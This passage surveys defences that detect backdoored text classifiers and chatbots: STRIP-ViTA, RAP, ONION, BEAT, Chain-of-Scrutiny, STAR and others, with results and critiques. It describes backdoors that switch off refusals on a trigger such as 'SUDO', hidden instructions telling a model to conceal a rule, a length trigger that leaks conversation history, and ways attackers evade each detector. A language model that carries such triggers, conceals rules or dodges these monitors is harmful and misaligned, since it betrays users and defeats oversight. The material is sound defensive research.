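STRIP blends two images by averaging their pixel values, but averaging two words does not give a third word. STRIP-ViTA, the extended test in Gao and colleagues' follow-up paper, therefore perturbs a text by replacing some of its words.

### Replacing words

To make one perturbed copy of a text, the defender's system does the following:

1. It draws a random text from the held-out clean set.
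2. It ranks the words of that text by TF-IDF.
3. It picks 70% of the words in the copy at random and replaces them with the highest-ranked words.

TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", measures how distinctive a word is of a text:

TF-IDF = (the word's share of the text) × log (number of texts / number of texts containing the word).

A word that occurs in every text, such as "the", scores 0 because the logarithm of 1 is 0. In a collection of 1,000 film reviews, a word that makes up 2% of one review and occurs in ten reviews scores 0.02 × log₁₀ 100 = 0.04. Gao and colleagues use the ranking to make the perturbation stronger, since distinctive words should push a clean text towards another class more than common words do. But a distinctive word, such as an actor's name, may not indicate whether the reviewer liked the film. The ranking also filters out little in their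 test, where the reviews are 100 words long and taking the top 70 words leaves out only the most ordinary ones.

Tasks with two classes need a further change. If a classifier sorts reviews into positive and negative, about half of the randomly drawn reviews belong to the class it has already predicted, and adding their words does not push the prediction toward the other class. This problem is much smaller with ten classes. For two-class tasks, Gao and colleagues first run the model on the incoming review, then draw replacement words only from reviews of the opposite class. Unlike the image version, this requires class labels for the held-out set.

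### How many trigger words survive

STRIP's first premise is that the trigger survives the perturbation. When 70% of the words are replaced, a one-word trigger survives in only 30% of copies. The table gives survival rates for longer triggers, assuming each word is replaced independently.

| Trigger words | Average number that survive | Copies that lose all of them | Copies that keep all of them |
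|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 49% | 9% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 24% | 0.8% |
| 7 | 2.1 | 8% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 3% | Under 0.001% |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.5% | Almost none |

Gao and colleagues explain their method with a one-word trigger, but their main tests use seven trigger words for film reviews and ten for consumer complaints. On their image models, STRIP caught a typical trojaned input only if the trigger worked in 66% to 88% of the copies. If text models are similar, and one surviving word is enough to produce the target class, a trigger needs four to six words before STRIP can catch it reliably, far more than the one word in their example. A trigger that works only if all its words survive is even harder to catch, because three words all survive in under 3% of copies.

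Gao and colleagues also tested triggers of 1 to 15 words on an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word, trained to sort complaints into ten categories. The FAR fell as the trigger grew longer, which they attribute to the strength of the attack, as they do with faint image triggers. The attack succeeded on only 69.86% of inputs with one trigger word, but on 98.09% with two, and longer triggers added at most two percentage points. Over the same range, the share of copies that keep at least one trigger word rises from 51% to 99.5%, so the survival of the trigger in these copies better explains the improvement beyond two words.

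### Adding a second recording

Perturbing speech is closer to perturbing images. STRIP-ViTA adds a randomly drawn held-out recording to the incoming one, so both voices sound at once. Gao and colleagues tested this on one-second recordings of the digits "zero" to "nine", with a burst of random noise as the trigger. Adding the recordings leaves the trigger at full volume, though the second voice can partly mask it.

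The tested noise triggers lasted 300, 500, 700 and 1,000 milliseconds. The 300 millisecond trigger succeeded 96.45% of the time, more often than the 500 millisecond (95.27%) and 700 millisecond (95.91%) triggers, and STRIP also detected it more easily. Detection followed the attack's success rate more closely than the trigger's length.

### Error rates at different thresholds

The table gives the FAR at four false rejection rates, with 100 copies per input. The 1D networks process the text or sound wave directly, while the 2D network processes a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time.

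| Task and model | FAR at 5% FRR | FAR at 3% FRR | FAR at 1% FRR | FAR at 0.5% FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews, LSTM, words from both classes | 6.50% | 10.3% | 24.0% | 32.6% |
| IMDB film reviews, LSTM, words from opposite class | 0.65% | 2.05% | 7.10% | 19.9% |
| Consumer complaints, LSTM | 1.30% | 3.50% | 19.6% | 36.9% |
| Consumer complaints, 1D network | 0.05% | 0.15% | 6.10% | 13.1% |
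| Speech commands, 1D network | 4.05% | 5.30% | 7.10% | 9.85% |
| Speech commands, 2D network | 4.65% | 5.45% | 7.80% | 9.35% |

The paper's abstract gives an average FAR of 1.1% for text at an FRR of 3%, but the three final text results average 1.9%, excluding the first row, which the opposite-class method replaced. The 1.1% equals the mean of 2.05% and 0.15%, which omits the complaints LSTM. The abstract's 3.55% for audio is the result for the 1D network alone, after excluding failed attacks. Averaging it with the 2D network's 5.45% gives 4.5%.

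For text, the results depend heavily on how many false alarms the defender can accept. Tightening the FRR from 5% to 0.5% raises the FAR 28-fold on the complaints LSTM, but only 2.4-fold on the 1D speech network. On the LSTM, the threshold drops from 0.685 to 0.336 bits, and more than a third of the trojaned complaints score between those two values, so the detector now misses them. On the speech network, about 90% of trojaned recordings score below even the strictest threshold of 0.019 bits, and few score between the old and new thresholds.

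Many trojaned texts therefore have scores well above zero, unlike the trojaned images in most of Gao and colleagues' tests. The main reason is that the model is often uncertain about copies that still contain part of the trigger. At an FRR of 0.5%, the threshold for film reviews is 0.215 bits. A two-class prediction has an entropy of at most 1 bit, so a review can exceed this threshold only if the model is uncertain about at least 22 of its 100 copies. All seven trigger words disappear from only about eight copies, give or take three. Since 19.9% of trojaned reviews passed, the model must often have been uncertain about copies that kept at least one trigger word.

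Drawing words only from the opposite class, rather than from both classes, cut the FAR for film reviews from 10.3% to 2.05% at an FRR of 3%. The method helped because it raised the scores of clean reviews more than those of trojaned ones. The higher clean scores moved the threshold from 0.180 to 0.293 bits. With the opposite-class method, 19.9% of trojaned reviews scored above 0.215 bits, whereas 6.5% scored above 0.196 bits with words from both classes.

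### Running times

For the timings, Gao and colleagues reduced the number of copies to 20 for text and 10 for speech, using the same rule as for images.

| Task | Prediction | STRIP-ViTA | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, LSTM | 11.77 ms | 49.33 ms | 61.10 ms |
| Complaints, LSTM | 83.56 ms | 117.8 ms | 201.4 ms |
| Speech, 1D network | 1.58 ms | 2.56 ms | 4.14 ms |

The last column assumes that the second column covers only the check, as the figure for images did. If so, the system takes 2.4 to 5.2 times as long with the check as without it. The error rates come from tests with 100 copies, as they did for images.

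### RAP: inserting a learned word

*RAP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021), short for "robustness-aware perturbation", avoids losing trigger words by leaving the original text intact and inserting one extra word at the beginning. The defender chooses a rare word, such as "cf", and adjusts only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. The aim is for the inserted word to lower the model's confidence moderately on clean texts of a class the defender wants to protect, such as "not spam".

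If Δ is the drop in the protected class's probability when the word is added, training minimises the average over clean texts of

λ × max(0, 0.1 − Δ) + max(0, Δ − 0.3),

where λ is a weight, normally 1. The first term penalises drops smaller than 0.1, and the second penalises drops larger than 0.3, because a word that strong might also overcome the trigger.

At run time, the defender checks only texts that the model assigns to the protected class. Suppose adding the word lowers a clean text's probability from 0.95 to 0.75 and a trojaned text's from 0.99 to 0.98. With a threshold of 0.08 for the drop, RAP passes the clean text and flags the trojaned one. The defender sets the threshold using the drops on clean texts. RAP needs only two model runs per text, but it is not a black-box test because the defender must be able to edit the model's weights.

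Yang and colleagues compared RAP with STRIP on BERT, a 2018 language model, using a single trigger word or a single trigger sentence. Even with these short triggers, every attack succeeded on more than 96% of trojaned texts. The table gives FARs at a nominal FRR of 1% for RAP, STRIP and ONION, a test that deletes words.

| Dataset | Average words | STRIP: word | STRIP: sentence | ONION: word | ONION: sentence | RAP: word | RAP: sentence |
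|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 229 | 3.9% | 27.8% | 7.7% | 99.2% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 135 | 31.4% | 31.0% | 3.5% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 78 | 5.1% | 1.4% | 4.8% | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Twitter, toxic posts | 17 | 10.7% | 29.9% | 52.2% | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Jigsaw, toxic comments | 64 | 72.8% | 82.8% | 27.7% | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Against a third attack, which changes only the embedding of the trigger word, STRIP's false acceptance rate (FAR) ranged from 1.1% on IMDB to 87.9% on Twitter. RAP's highest FAR was 9.7%, on Jigsaw.

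These results overstate how well STRIP would do in practice, because Yang and colleagues tried replacing between 5% and 90% of the words and reported the best setting for each attack and dataset. A defender without trojaned samples could not have found that setting. It ranged from 5% to 70%, and on Twitter it was 5%, or about one word per post. In texts this short, replacing more words is likely to remove the trigger, while replacing fewer hardly changes a clean post. Replacing words also easily breaks long trigger sentences. The 14-word trigger for IMDB survives intact in about 49% of copies when STRIP replaces 5% of the text, but almost never when it replaces 70%.

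STRIP's low FAR for single words on IMDB is surprising, because its best setting there replaced 40% of the words and so removed the trigger from two copies in five. The source of the replacement words may explain it. The trojaned texts were negative reviews that the trigger turned positive, and the replacement words also came from negative reviews. A copy that keeps the trigger might be classified as 99% positive, with an entropy of 0.08 bits, and one that loses it might be classified as 97% negative, with an entropy of 0.19 bits. Both entropies are low, so their average is low even though the predictions contradict each other. STRIP benefits here from ignoring that disagreement, because a clean positive review with negative words mixed in gives uncertain predictions and a higher score.

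RAP also worked after the researchers had fine-tuned the trojaned models on clean data. Its FARs were 0% to 8.9% at the same nominal FRR, compared with 10.6% to 70.6% for STRIP. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could remove the difference RAP measures by training the model to be equally robust on clean texts.

### ONION: deleting words that do not fit

ONION, by Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), looks for trigger words in the text without running the suspect classifier at all. It uses GPT-2, a separate language model, to compute the text's *perplexity*, which measures how hard the text is to predict word by word. A perplexity of 50 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. ONION deletes each word in turn and computes the perplexity again. If p₀ is the perplexity of the full text and pᵢ the perplexity without word i, the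 suspicion score of that word is

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ.

A meaningless trigger such as "tq" in the middle of a sentence makes the text much harder to predict, so deleting it gives a large positive score. ONION removes every word whose score is above a threshold and passes the rest to the classifier. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) uses ONION as a detector and treats a large change in perplexity as a sign that the whole text is trojaned.

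ONION removed the trigger from 690 of 912 trojaned film-review sentences, each containing one rare trigger word. The attack still succeeded on 18% of those 690 and on all 222 sentences where the trigger remained, or 38% overall. ONION sometimes mistakes rare but legitimate words for triggers. In one clean sentence, "soccer" scored 86.90, slightly above the 86.88 for the trigger "mb" in a trojaned one. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by only about one percentage point on average across Qi and colleagues' tests.

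ONION fails on the trigger sentences in Yang and colleagues' comparison because each one is fluent, so deleting any single word barely changes the perplexity. In toxic posts, insults are often rare words, and once ONION deletes them, the classifier may classify the post as inoffensive, which is what the attacker wanted. ONION also needs more computation for longer texts, with about 230 perplexity calculations for an average IMDB review.

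### BBCaL and a comparison from 2026

Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) developed BBCaL, a test for images that adds random noise at seven increasing strengths, starting from zero, and records the strength at which the predicted class first changes. It flags an image if the class changes very early, which tends to happen with fragile, input-specific triggers, or very late, which tends to happen with strong, fixed ones. BBCaL uses only predicted labels. On CIFAR-10, its average AUROC over nine attacks was 0.91, compared with 0.75 for STRIP.

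Noise of this kind cannot be added to words, so Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, adapted BBCaL to check whether a label stays the same when the text is edited. They tested it on Qwen2.5 and Mistral, two open 7-billion-parameter language models that they had fine-tuned into trojaned classifiers. Nearly all the attacks succeeded on more than 99% of trojaned inputs. The table gives average AUROCs over five datasets for Qwen2.5. The last column is Liu and Zou's own test, Groundedness Drift.

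| Trigger | ONION | BBCaL, adapted to text | Groundedness Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 0.860 | 0.231 | 0.986 |
| Two rare words | 0.856 | 0.483 | 0.992 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.671 | 0.270 | 0.996 |
| Natural-sounding sentence | 0.488 | 0.293 | 0.945 |

ONION again detected rare words much better than sentences. At an FRR of 5%, an average of 44% of trojaned inputs with one rare word as the trigger still passed the test and produced the target class, compared with 99% for natural-sounding sentences.

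BBCaL's scores were reversed for three of the four triggers. This would happen if the adapted score treated unstable labels as suspicious, because a strong trigger keeps the label stable under editing. Reversing the score would turn 0.231 into 0.769, so the edits did carry information. The original image test flags both extremes for this reason, but its success on images is little evidence of how well a particular text version will work.

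Groundedness Drift asks the classifier for a label and a one-sentence summary of the unperturbed text, then measures how much of the summary's wording comes from the input. A trigger often changes the label without producing a summary that the text supports. When Liu and Zou trained the trojaned model to give convincing summaries as well, the AUROC on news articles fell to between 0.37 and 0.57. They did not include STRIP in their comparison, so their results do not update Yang and colleagues' results for STRIP on BERT.

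### Triggers that no single word carries

An attacker can also use sentence structure as the trigger. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes attacks that paraphrase each text to fit a chosen syntactic template. If the template opens with a subordinate clause, for instance, "the film bored me" might become "when I watched the film, it bored me". For a stylistic trigger, the attacker rewrites each text in a particular style, such as that of a poem or an old book. The words differ between trojaned texts, and each word may be ordinary.

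STRIP-ViTA should do badly against syntactic and stylistic triggers because replacing 70% of the words at random breaks up the grammar of nearly every copy, even though some of the original words remain. ONION deletes odd words, but these triggers don't add any, and Qi and colleagues concede that it has difficulty with syntactic triggers. RAP has a better chance in principle because it adds one word and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. Yang and colleagues argue that their reasoning extends to triggers that vary from text to text, but they tested only fixed words and sentences. Liu and Zou's four attacks also insert words or sentences, so neither comparison measures detection of syntactic or stylistic triggers.

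The closest measurements are from image tests. Hu and colleagues tested one attack that applies a photo filter and another, DFST, that makes pictures look like sunset scenes. STRIP's AUROCs for the two were 0.54 and 0.70 on CIFAR-10, and 0.46 and 0.51 on a subset of ImageNet. BBCaL scored between 0.77 and 0.90 in the same four tests. This advantage may not carry over to text, where an adapted version of BBCaL failed even on simple triggers.

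Paraphrasing is a more direct defence against syntactic triggers. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) describes two methods that removed many of these triggers in earlier experiments. One translates the text into another language and back, and the other rewrites it with a different sentence structure. Both roughly preserve the meaning, so a clean text should usually keep its class. A defender could therefore flag any text whose class changes after paraphrasing. This test reverses STRIP's rule and would miss a rare trigger word that the paraphrase preserved.

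## Language models that generate text

The text models in the previous section choose from a short list of labels. A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. The number of possible answers is practically unlimited, so STRIP has no fixed list of classes over which to compute the entropy of a whole answer.

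STRIP also relies on clean inputs changing class under perturbation. With a chatbot, adding a second text to a prompt changes what a correct answer would be, so a different answer is not a sign of uncertainty. Refusals cause the opposite problem, because a model with safety training gives most harmful requests a standard refusal and usually still refuses after someone adds a few harmless words. A harmful request without any trigger therefore gets very stable answers, which STRIP would treat as a sign of a trojan.

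The trojan may not produce a fixed output. An attacker can train a chatbot to carry out any harmful request that contains the trigger and to refuse the same request without it. *Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this attack *backdoor unalignment*. The trojaned answers differ from one request to the next, so the defender cannot look for a prediction that stays the same.

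### Substitutes for the entropy score

The closest substitute for STRIP's entropy over classes is the entropy of the answer's first token, averaged over the perturbed prompts. Computing it requires token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold or give only for the most likely tokens. The entropy can also be high when the answers are alike and low when they differ. If a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.4 and "Certainly" and "Yes" 0.3 each, the entropy is 1.57 bits, although all three words begin the same kind of answer. If the model always starts with "I", the entropy is 0 bits, even when half the answers continue "I can't help with that" and the other half comply.

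A defender who sees only text can sample several answers and measure how similar they are, usually by converting each answer into a vector with a separate embedding model and comparing the vectors. This works without token probabilities but requires several answers per prompt. The comparison can also be misleading. An embedding model may place "Take the tablets with food" and "Do not take the tablets with food" close together because their wording is similar, despite their opposite meanings, and it may place two good suggestions for a cat's name far apart.

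The third option is to group the sampled answers by meaning and compute the entropy of the groups' shares. Ten refusals in ten different wordings form one group, so their entropy is 0, whereas counting each wording as its own class would give 3.32 bits. Six refusals and four compliant answers give 0.97 bits. The defender needs a second model to judge which answers mean the same, and its mistakes change the score. Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of the shares.

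Grouping answers by meaning corrects for differences in wording, but a harmful request without a trigger still has an entropy of 0. With the trigger, the model follows the perturbed prompts, and because their content differs, its answers may fall into many groups. A test that flags low entropy would then flag the requests without the trigger instead of those with it.

Researchers have published few measurements of STRIP-style scores on large language models. Apart from a test of length triggers in *MetaBackdoor*, the clearest ones are small. Yi and colleagues tried a simplified version on a trojaned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot from 2024. They appended the same question, about learning to fly a kite, to each prompt and measured how much the probabilities for the first word of the answer changed. The scores of trojaned and clean prompts overlapped heavily. Because the experiment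 used a single added question and measured a shift instead of average entropy, it tests STRIP's reasoning more than its exact formula.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found STRIP's entropy signal reversed in a comparison of three clean and three trojaned LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adapt a language model to a task. The clean adapters had average entropies between 0.088 and 0.263 because they confidently kept the label "injection" whatever harmless text followed. The trojaned adapters averaged between 0.479 and 0.528 because the trigger and the added text pushed the prediction towards different labels. Treating low entropy as a sign of a trojan gave an AUROC of 0. With three adapters in each group, random scores would produce a complete reversal one time in 20. The comparison also ranks whole adapters, so it does not measure how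 well STRIP separates inputs to a single model.

### BEAT: adding a request the model should refuse

Yi and colleagues developed BEAT, a test that checks whether an incoming prompt weakens the model's refusals. It joins the prompt to a *probe*, a harmful request that the model normally refuses. If the prompt contains a trigger that switches off refusals, the model becomes much more likely to comply with the probe. A clean prompt, whether harmless or harmful, has little effect on the refusal.

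The procedure has five steps:

1. The defender chooses a probe from a pool of harmful requests and samples K answers to it, keeping only the first few tokens of each. The main tests used ten answers of ten tokens.
2. When a prompt arrives, the system places it after the probe and samples K answers to the combined text.
3. An embedding model converts all the answers into vectors.
4. The system computes the distance between the two sets of vectors.
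5. It flags the prompt if the distance is above a threshold.

The distance is the earth mover's distance, the least total movement that turns one set of points into the other. If dᵢⱼ is the cosine distance between answer i to the probe alone and answer j to the combined text, then

D = minimum of Σ fᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ,

where the weights fᵢⱼ are never negative and add up to 1/K for each answer in either set. Because both sets have K answers, D equals the average distance under the best one-to-one pairing. Suppose two refusals are typically 0.05 apart and a refusal and a compliant answer are 0.80 apart. If all ten answers to the probe alone are refusals and eight of the ten combined answers comply, D is (2 × 0.05 + 8 × 0.80) / 10 = 0.65. If a clean prompt leaves all ten refusals in place, D is 0.05. These distances are invented.

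Like STRIP, BEAT keeps the incoming text whole and adds other content, and a trigger should control the answer despite that content. STRIP adds clean material to disturb a clean input's prediction, so a stable prediction is suspicious. BEAT instead adds material that the model is known to refuse consistently, and looks for a large shift in the answer. It still relies on two of STRIP's three premises, that the trigger survives the joining and that it dominates the answer. The third premise is now that a clean input leaves the refusal unchanged.

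A harmless probe would not work, because the model answers harmless questions whether or not the trigger is present. The probe should also be one that the model refuses nearly every time, so Yi and colleagues choose the candidate with the most consistent answers:

consistency = 1 − (average cosine distance over all pairs of answers).

A high value could in principle also mean that the model always complies, so the measure relies on the model having been trained to refuse. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the most consistent of ten candidates gave an AUROC of 0.998 for a one-word trigger, compared with 0.985 for the least consistent. Averaging over five probes raised the AUROC to 1.

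### Results and running time

Yi and colleagues used fine-tuning to trojan the chatbots Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and GPT-3.5-turbo, the last through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service. Of the 150 training examples, 50 paired a harmful request containing a trigger with a harmful answer. The triggers were the word "SUDO", a three-word invented phrase and a passage of Shakespeare. Yi and colleagues also used five public models based on Llama-2-7B, which attackers had trojaned by corrupting the human preference data used in training.

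The table gives averages on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. The deletion test removes one word at a time and measures the largest change in the answer. The paraphrase test translates the prompt into German and back.

| Test | AUROC, fine-tuned models | Caught at 5% FRR | AUROC, preference-data models | Caught at 5% FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | 0.851 | 46% | 0.889 | 62% |
| Deletion | 0.839 | 37% | 0.826 | 20% |
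| Paraphrase | 0.873 | 49% | 0.810 | 31% |
| BEAT | 0.997 | 100% | 0.996 | 100% |

On a second set of harmful requests, BEAT's average AUROC was also 0.996, and its lowest value in any setting was 0.984. BEAT scored above 0.995 on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with the one-word trigger. When the researchers used 100 harmless prompts to set the threshold for a target FRR of 5%, the actual rate was 5% to 8%, and BEAT caught 99% to 100% of trojaned prompts.

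The choice of distance made little difference to BEAT's performance. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average AUROC over the three fine-tuning triggers was 0.999 with the earth mover's distance, 0.993 when a second model judged whether the answers contradicted each other, and 0.991 when the test compared only how often each first word appeared. BEAT evidently gains more from the probe than from how it measures the shift.

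The system can store the answers to the probe in advance, so each new prompt requires generating ten short answers, or 100 tokens in total. Generating them together took 0.67 seconds, compared with 2.78 seconds one at a time, and the whole check took about 0.9 seconds per prompt. Comparing only first words took about 0.4 seconds. Longer answers took more computation and also made the original test slightly worse, because a model's stated reasons for refusing vary. For a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, the test would need a longer sample or one that starts at the final answer.

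### Where BEAT fails

BEAT detects only triggers that unlock refused behaviour. A trigger that makes a model insert faulty code or recommend one company's products may leave its refusal of the probe unchanged. Yi and colleagues argue that such trojans matter less because the wrong answer affects at most the person who entered the trigger, who is usually the attacker. That argument does not hold when someone other than the attacker can activate the trojan. In one *MetaBackdoor* experiment, an ordinary conversation became long enough to activate the trojan, and the model then wrote an email command containing the user's conversation history.

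Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested BEAT on a trojan that changes the label in text classification. Each of three rare words triggered the trojan every time. BEAT's AUROC ranged from 0.340 to 0.926 over six combinations of model and task, but it never caught more than 2% of trojaned inputs at an FRR of 5%. Even with the AUROC of 0.926, it caught only 1%, because a few clean inputs scored higher than nearly all the trojaned ones.

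BEAT also did badly in their tests of a trojan that does switch off refusals. They used models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, smaller than those Yi and colleagues used. The compliance rates in the table come from two other experiments in the same paper that applied the same attack to these models.

| Model | Complied without trigger | Complied with trigger | BEAT's AUROC | Caught at 5% FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
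| Llama-1B | 96–100% | 94–100% | 0.386 | 2% |
| Llama-3B | 4–12% | 64–74% | 0.042 | 0% |
| Llama-3B-Instruct | 0–0% | 80–84% | 0.744 | 2% |
| Qwen-4B | 0–0% | 62–70% | 0.099 | 0% |
| Qwen-4B-Instruct | 0–0% | 4–8% | 0.492 | 0% |

Two of these failures have simple explanations. Llama-1B complied with nearly every harmful request even without the trigger, so there were few refusals for the trigger to remove. The trigger hardly worked on Qwen-4B-Instruct, so there was little to detect.

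Li, Liu and colleagues attribute the reversed scores on Llama-3B and Qwen-4B to a lack of safety training, which they say makes these models comply even with clean inputs. The compliance rates do not support this, since both models rarely or never complied without the trigger. Small models may instead have answered a harmless question placed after the probe, and BEAT would count that answer as a large shift. The Llama-3B-Instruct result is the hardest to explain away, because the model complied only when the trigger was present, as BEAT requires, yet BEAT caught just 2% of trojaned inputs. Until someone repeats both sets of experiments with the same code and training data, BEAT's near-perfect results on the earlier models are weak evidence of how well it works on others.

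Attackers can also adapt. Yi and colleagues tested several ways to evade BEAT on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Change to the attack | BEAT's AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trigger is a sentence structure | 0.937 |
| Attacker knows the probe and trains the model to refuse it | 0.426 |
| Model starts with a refusal, then complies | 0.474 |
| Injected instruction tells the model to start with a refusal | 0.886 |

Using three probes instead of one raised the first result to 0.965. Keeping the probe secret and changing it regularly makes the second attack much harder. Sampling 50 tokens instead of ten raised the third result to 0.961, although an attacker could respond with a longer opening refusal. Training the trojaned model to stay close to a clean model's answers helped the attacker less, because it lowered the AUROC to 0.800 only when the attack's success rate had fallen to 15%.

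### Checking the stated reasoning

A defender can ask the model to explain its answer instead of adding text to the prompt. Normally, the explanation should draw on the input and support the answer. If a trigger determines the answer, the explanation may support a different answer.

In *Chain-of-Scrutiny*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2024) give the model a worked example that restates a question, assesses each option and then chooses one. The model follows the same steps for the incoming question. A judge (GPT-4 in their tests) raises an alarm if the new answer differs from the original one, or if the reasoning contradicts the original answer or mentions a trigger or special rule. In one case, a trojaned model reasoned that comparing an object's actual and apparent brightness can help estimate its distance, then chose "its size".

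These tests placed the attack in the prompt, not in the model's weights. The researchers acted as a dishonest service that adds hidden instructions to a user's request, telling the model to answer C whenever "cf" appears and to conceal the rule. The table gives results for the 2024 versions of two commercial models. The false alarms come from clean questions without the malicious instructions.

| Questions | GPT-4: caught | GPT-4: false alarms | Gemini: caught | Gemini: false alarms |
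|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86% | 19% | 87% | 26% |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 92% | 16% | 72% | 24% |
| School science (ARC) | 95% | 3% | 87% | 6% |
| Algebra (AQuA) | 91% | 57% | 81% | 77% |

Most of these false alarm rates are too high for a filter that runs on every prompt. Step-by-step reasoning often changes an answer for legitimate reasons, particularly in algebra, and the first rule flags any change. Li, Mao and colleagues suggest dropping that rule and looking only for reasoning that contradicts its own conclusion. This would miss trojaned inputs on which reasoning produces the right answer, but those do no harm if the user receives that answer.

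Liu and Zou adapted Chain-of-Scrutiny to classifiers with trojans in their weights. Its average AUROC over five datasets and four triggers was only 0.52 on Qwen2.5 and 0.65 on Mistral. A model with a trojan in its weights may be less able to reason independently of its trigger than a clean model that has received a malicious instruction. The tasks and scoring also changed between the two papers, so trojans in the weights may not explain the whole decline.

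Their own test, Groundedness Drift, compares the model's short summary with the input. Its score is

D = 1 − max(G₁, G₂),

where G₁ is the share of the summary's content words that appear in the input, and G₂ is the summary's greatest TF-IDF similarity to any one clause of the input. Suppose a trigger makes the model label "the plot drags and the jokes fall flat" as positive, with the summary "a delightful film". The summary shares no content words with the review, so D is 1. A summary such as "the jokes fall flat" would score 0.

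On Mistral, this test had an AUROC of at least 0.993 for every trigger and dataset. On Qwen2.5, the AUROC fell to 0.749 for natural-sounding trigger sentences in news articles, and half of those attacks went undetected at a nominal FRR of 5%. A fluent trigger sentence can supply words for a plausible summary. Both models had learned false labels but not matching false explanations, which is the easiest case for this test.

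To catch attackers who also train the model's explanations, Liu and Zou added a second check, which perturbs the input. The model must quote the passages that support its label. The system then runs the classifier on the quotes alone, on the article without them, and on up to five separate parts of the article. Most parts of a genuine sports story should still be classified as sport, whereas a short trigger can affect only the parts that contain it. It is therefore suspicious if the labels for the parts disagree with the label for the whole article.

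This raised the AUROC on news articles with camouflaged explanations from 0.57 or less to between 0.63 and 0.67. At an FRR of 10%, between 46% and 63% of trojaned articles still received the target label and passed, compared with 69% to 92% with Groundedness Drift alone. The check uses the compromised model to evaluate its own evidence, and even accurately quoted words may not have caused the label.

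### STAR and the cost of repeated queries

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, object that tests which repeatedly query a model with altered inputs are too slow and expensive for live services. STAR lets the model answer once, then measures how much the input raised the probability of each token in the written reasoning. For token number t, the score is

sₜ = log Qₜ − log Pₜ,

where Qₜ is the token's probability given the input and the reasoning so far, and Pₜ is its probability given the reasoning alone. The first comes from the original run. The second requires one extra pass over the finished reasoning with the input removed, which is much faster than writing a new answer. STAR still compares behaviour under two conditions, as a perturbation test does, but its perturbation is to delete the entire input.

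A clean question also makes its own reasoning more likely, so STAR looks for an unusually strong and lasting increase. It keeps a running total,

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + sₜ − 2),

and raises an alarm when the total passes 8.5. If successive scores are 5, 6, 1 and 7, the total goes from 3 to 7, 6 and 11, and the fourth token sets off the alarm. With natural logarithms, a token adds to the total only if the input made it more than about 7.4 times as probable. STAR ignores the first ten tokens, when there is too little reasoning for a reliable Pₜ.

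Park and colleagues tested attacks that hide malicious reasoning in the prompt without changing the model's weights. On Llama3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the AUROC was at least 0.988 for every attack and dataset. With a fixed threshold, however, F1 scores for attacks in the system instructions on Qwen3 8B were only 0.61 to 0.75. Some results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model cannot be right. For example, one test reportedly caught 99% of attacks at an FRR of 5%, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.94, but its reported AUROC was 0.827.

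On school mathematics problems with Llama3 8B, STAR took 0.21 seconds, Chain-of-Scrutiny 1.15 and ONION 8.95. The paper's advertised 42-fold speed-up is over ONION; STAR was only about 5.5 times as fast as Chain-of-Scrutiny. STAR also needs token probabilities, so the company that runs the model can use it more easily than a customer can.

Park and colleagues then placed the malicious reasoning at the start of the answer, which STAR does not check. They conclude that evading STAR this way makes the attack less successful, and it usually did. But on Qwen3 32B with one set of questions, the attack's success rate rose by 2.8 percentage points while STAR caught only 25% of attacks at an FRR of 5%. Park and colleagues expect STAR to also work on trojans in a model's weights, but have not tested this. A model trained to give malicious reasoning might assign that reasoning a high probability even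 without the input, which would raise Pₜ and lower the score.

### Triggers that are conditions

A language model can respond to the meaning or circumstances of a prompt, so its trigger need not be a particular string. Li, Liu and colleagues describe triggers as conditions, and their examples include themes and cues that work across languages. Adding or removing text can make such a condition true or false, or leave it unchanged.

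*MetaBackdoor* shows that a perturbation can activate a trojan. The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, to misbehave on inputs of at least 90 tokens. They ran STRIP with 15 copies per input, mixing about 60 tokens of other text into each copy, and averaged the entropy of the first token over 50 inputs at each length.

| Original length (tokens) | Approximate length after mixing | Clean model | Trojaned model |
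|---|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 85–94 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 35–44 | 95–104 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 45–54 | 105–114 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 55–64 | 115–124 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 65–70 | 125–130 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

None of these inputs was originally trojaned, because all were shorter than 90 tokens. STRIP made them long enough to activate the trojan and then recorded low entropy. The low scores can reveal that the model is trojaned if the defender has a clean model to compare, which is rare. They do not separate trojaned from clean inputs, because a trojaned input of 100 tokens should also score near zero. A threshold set from clean inputs of 65 to 70 tokens would itself be close to zero.

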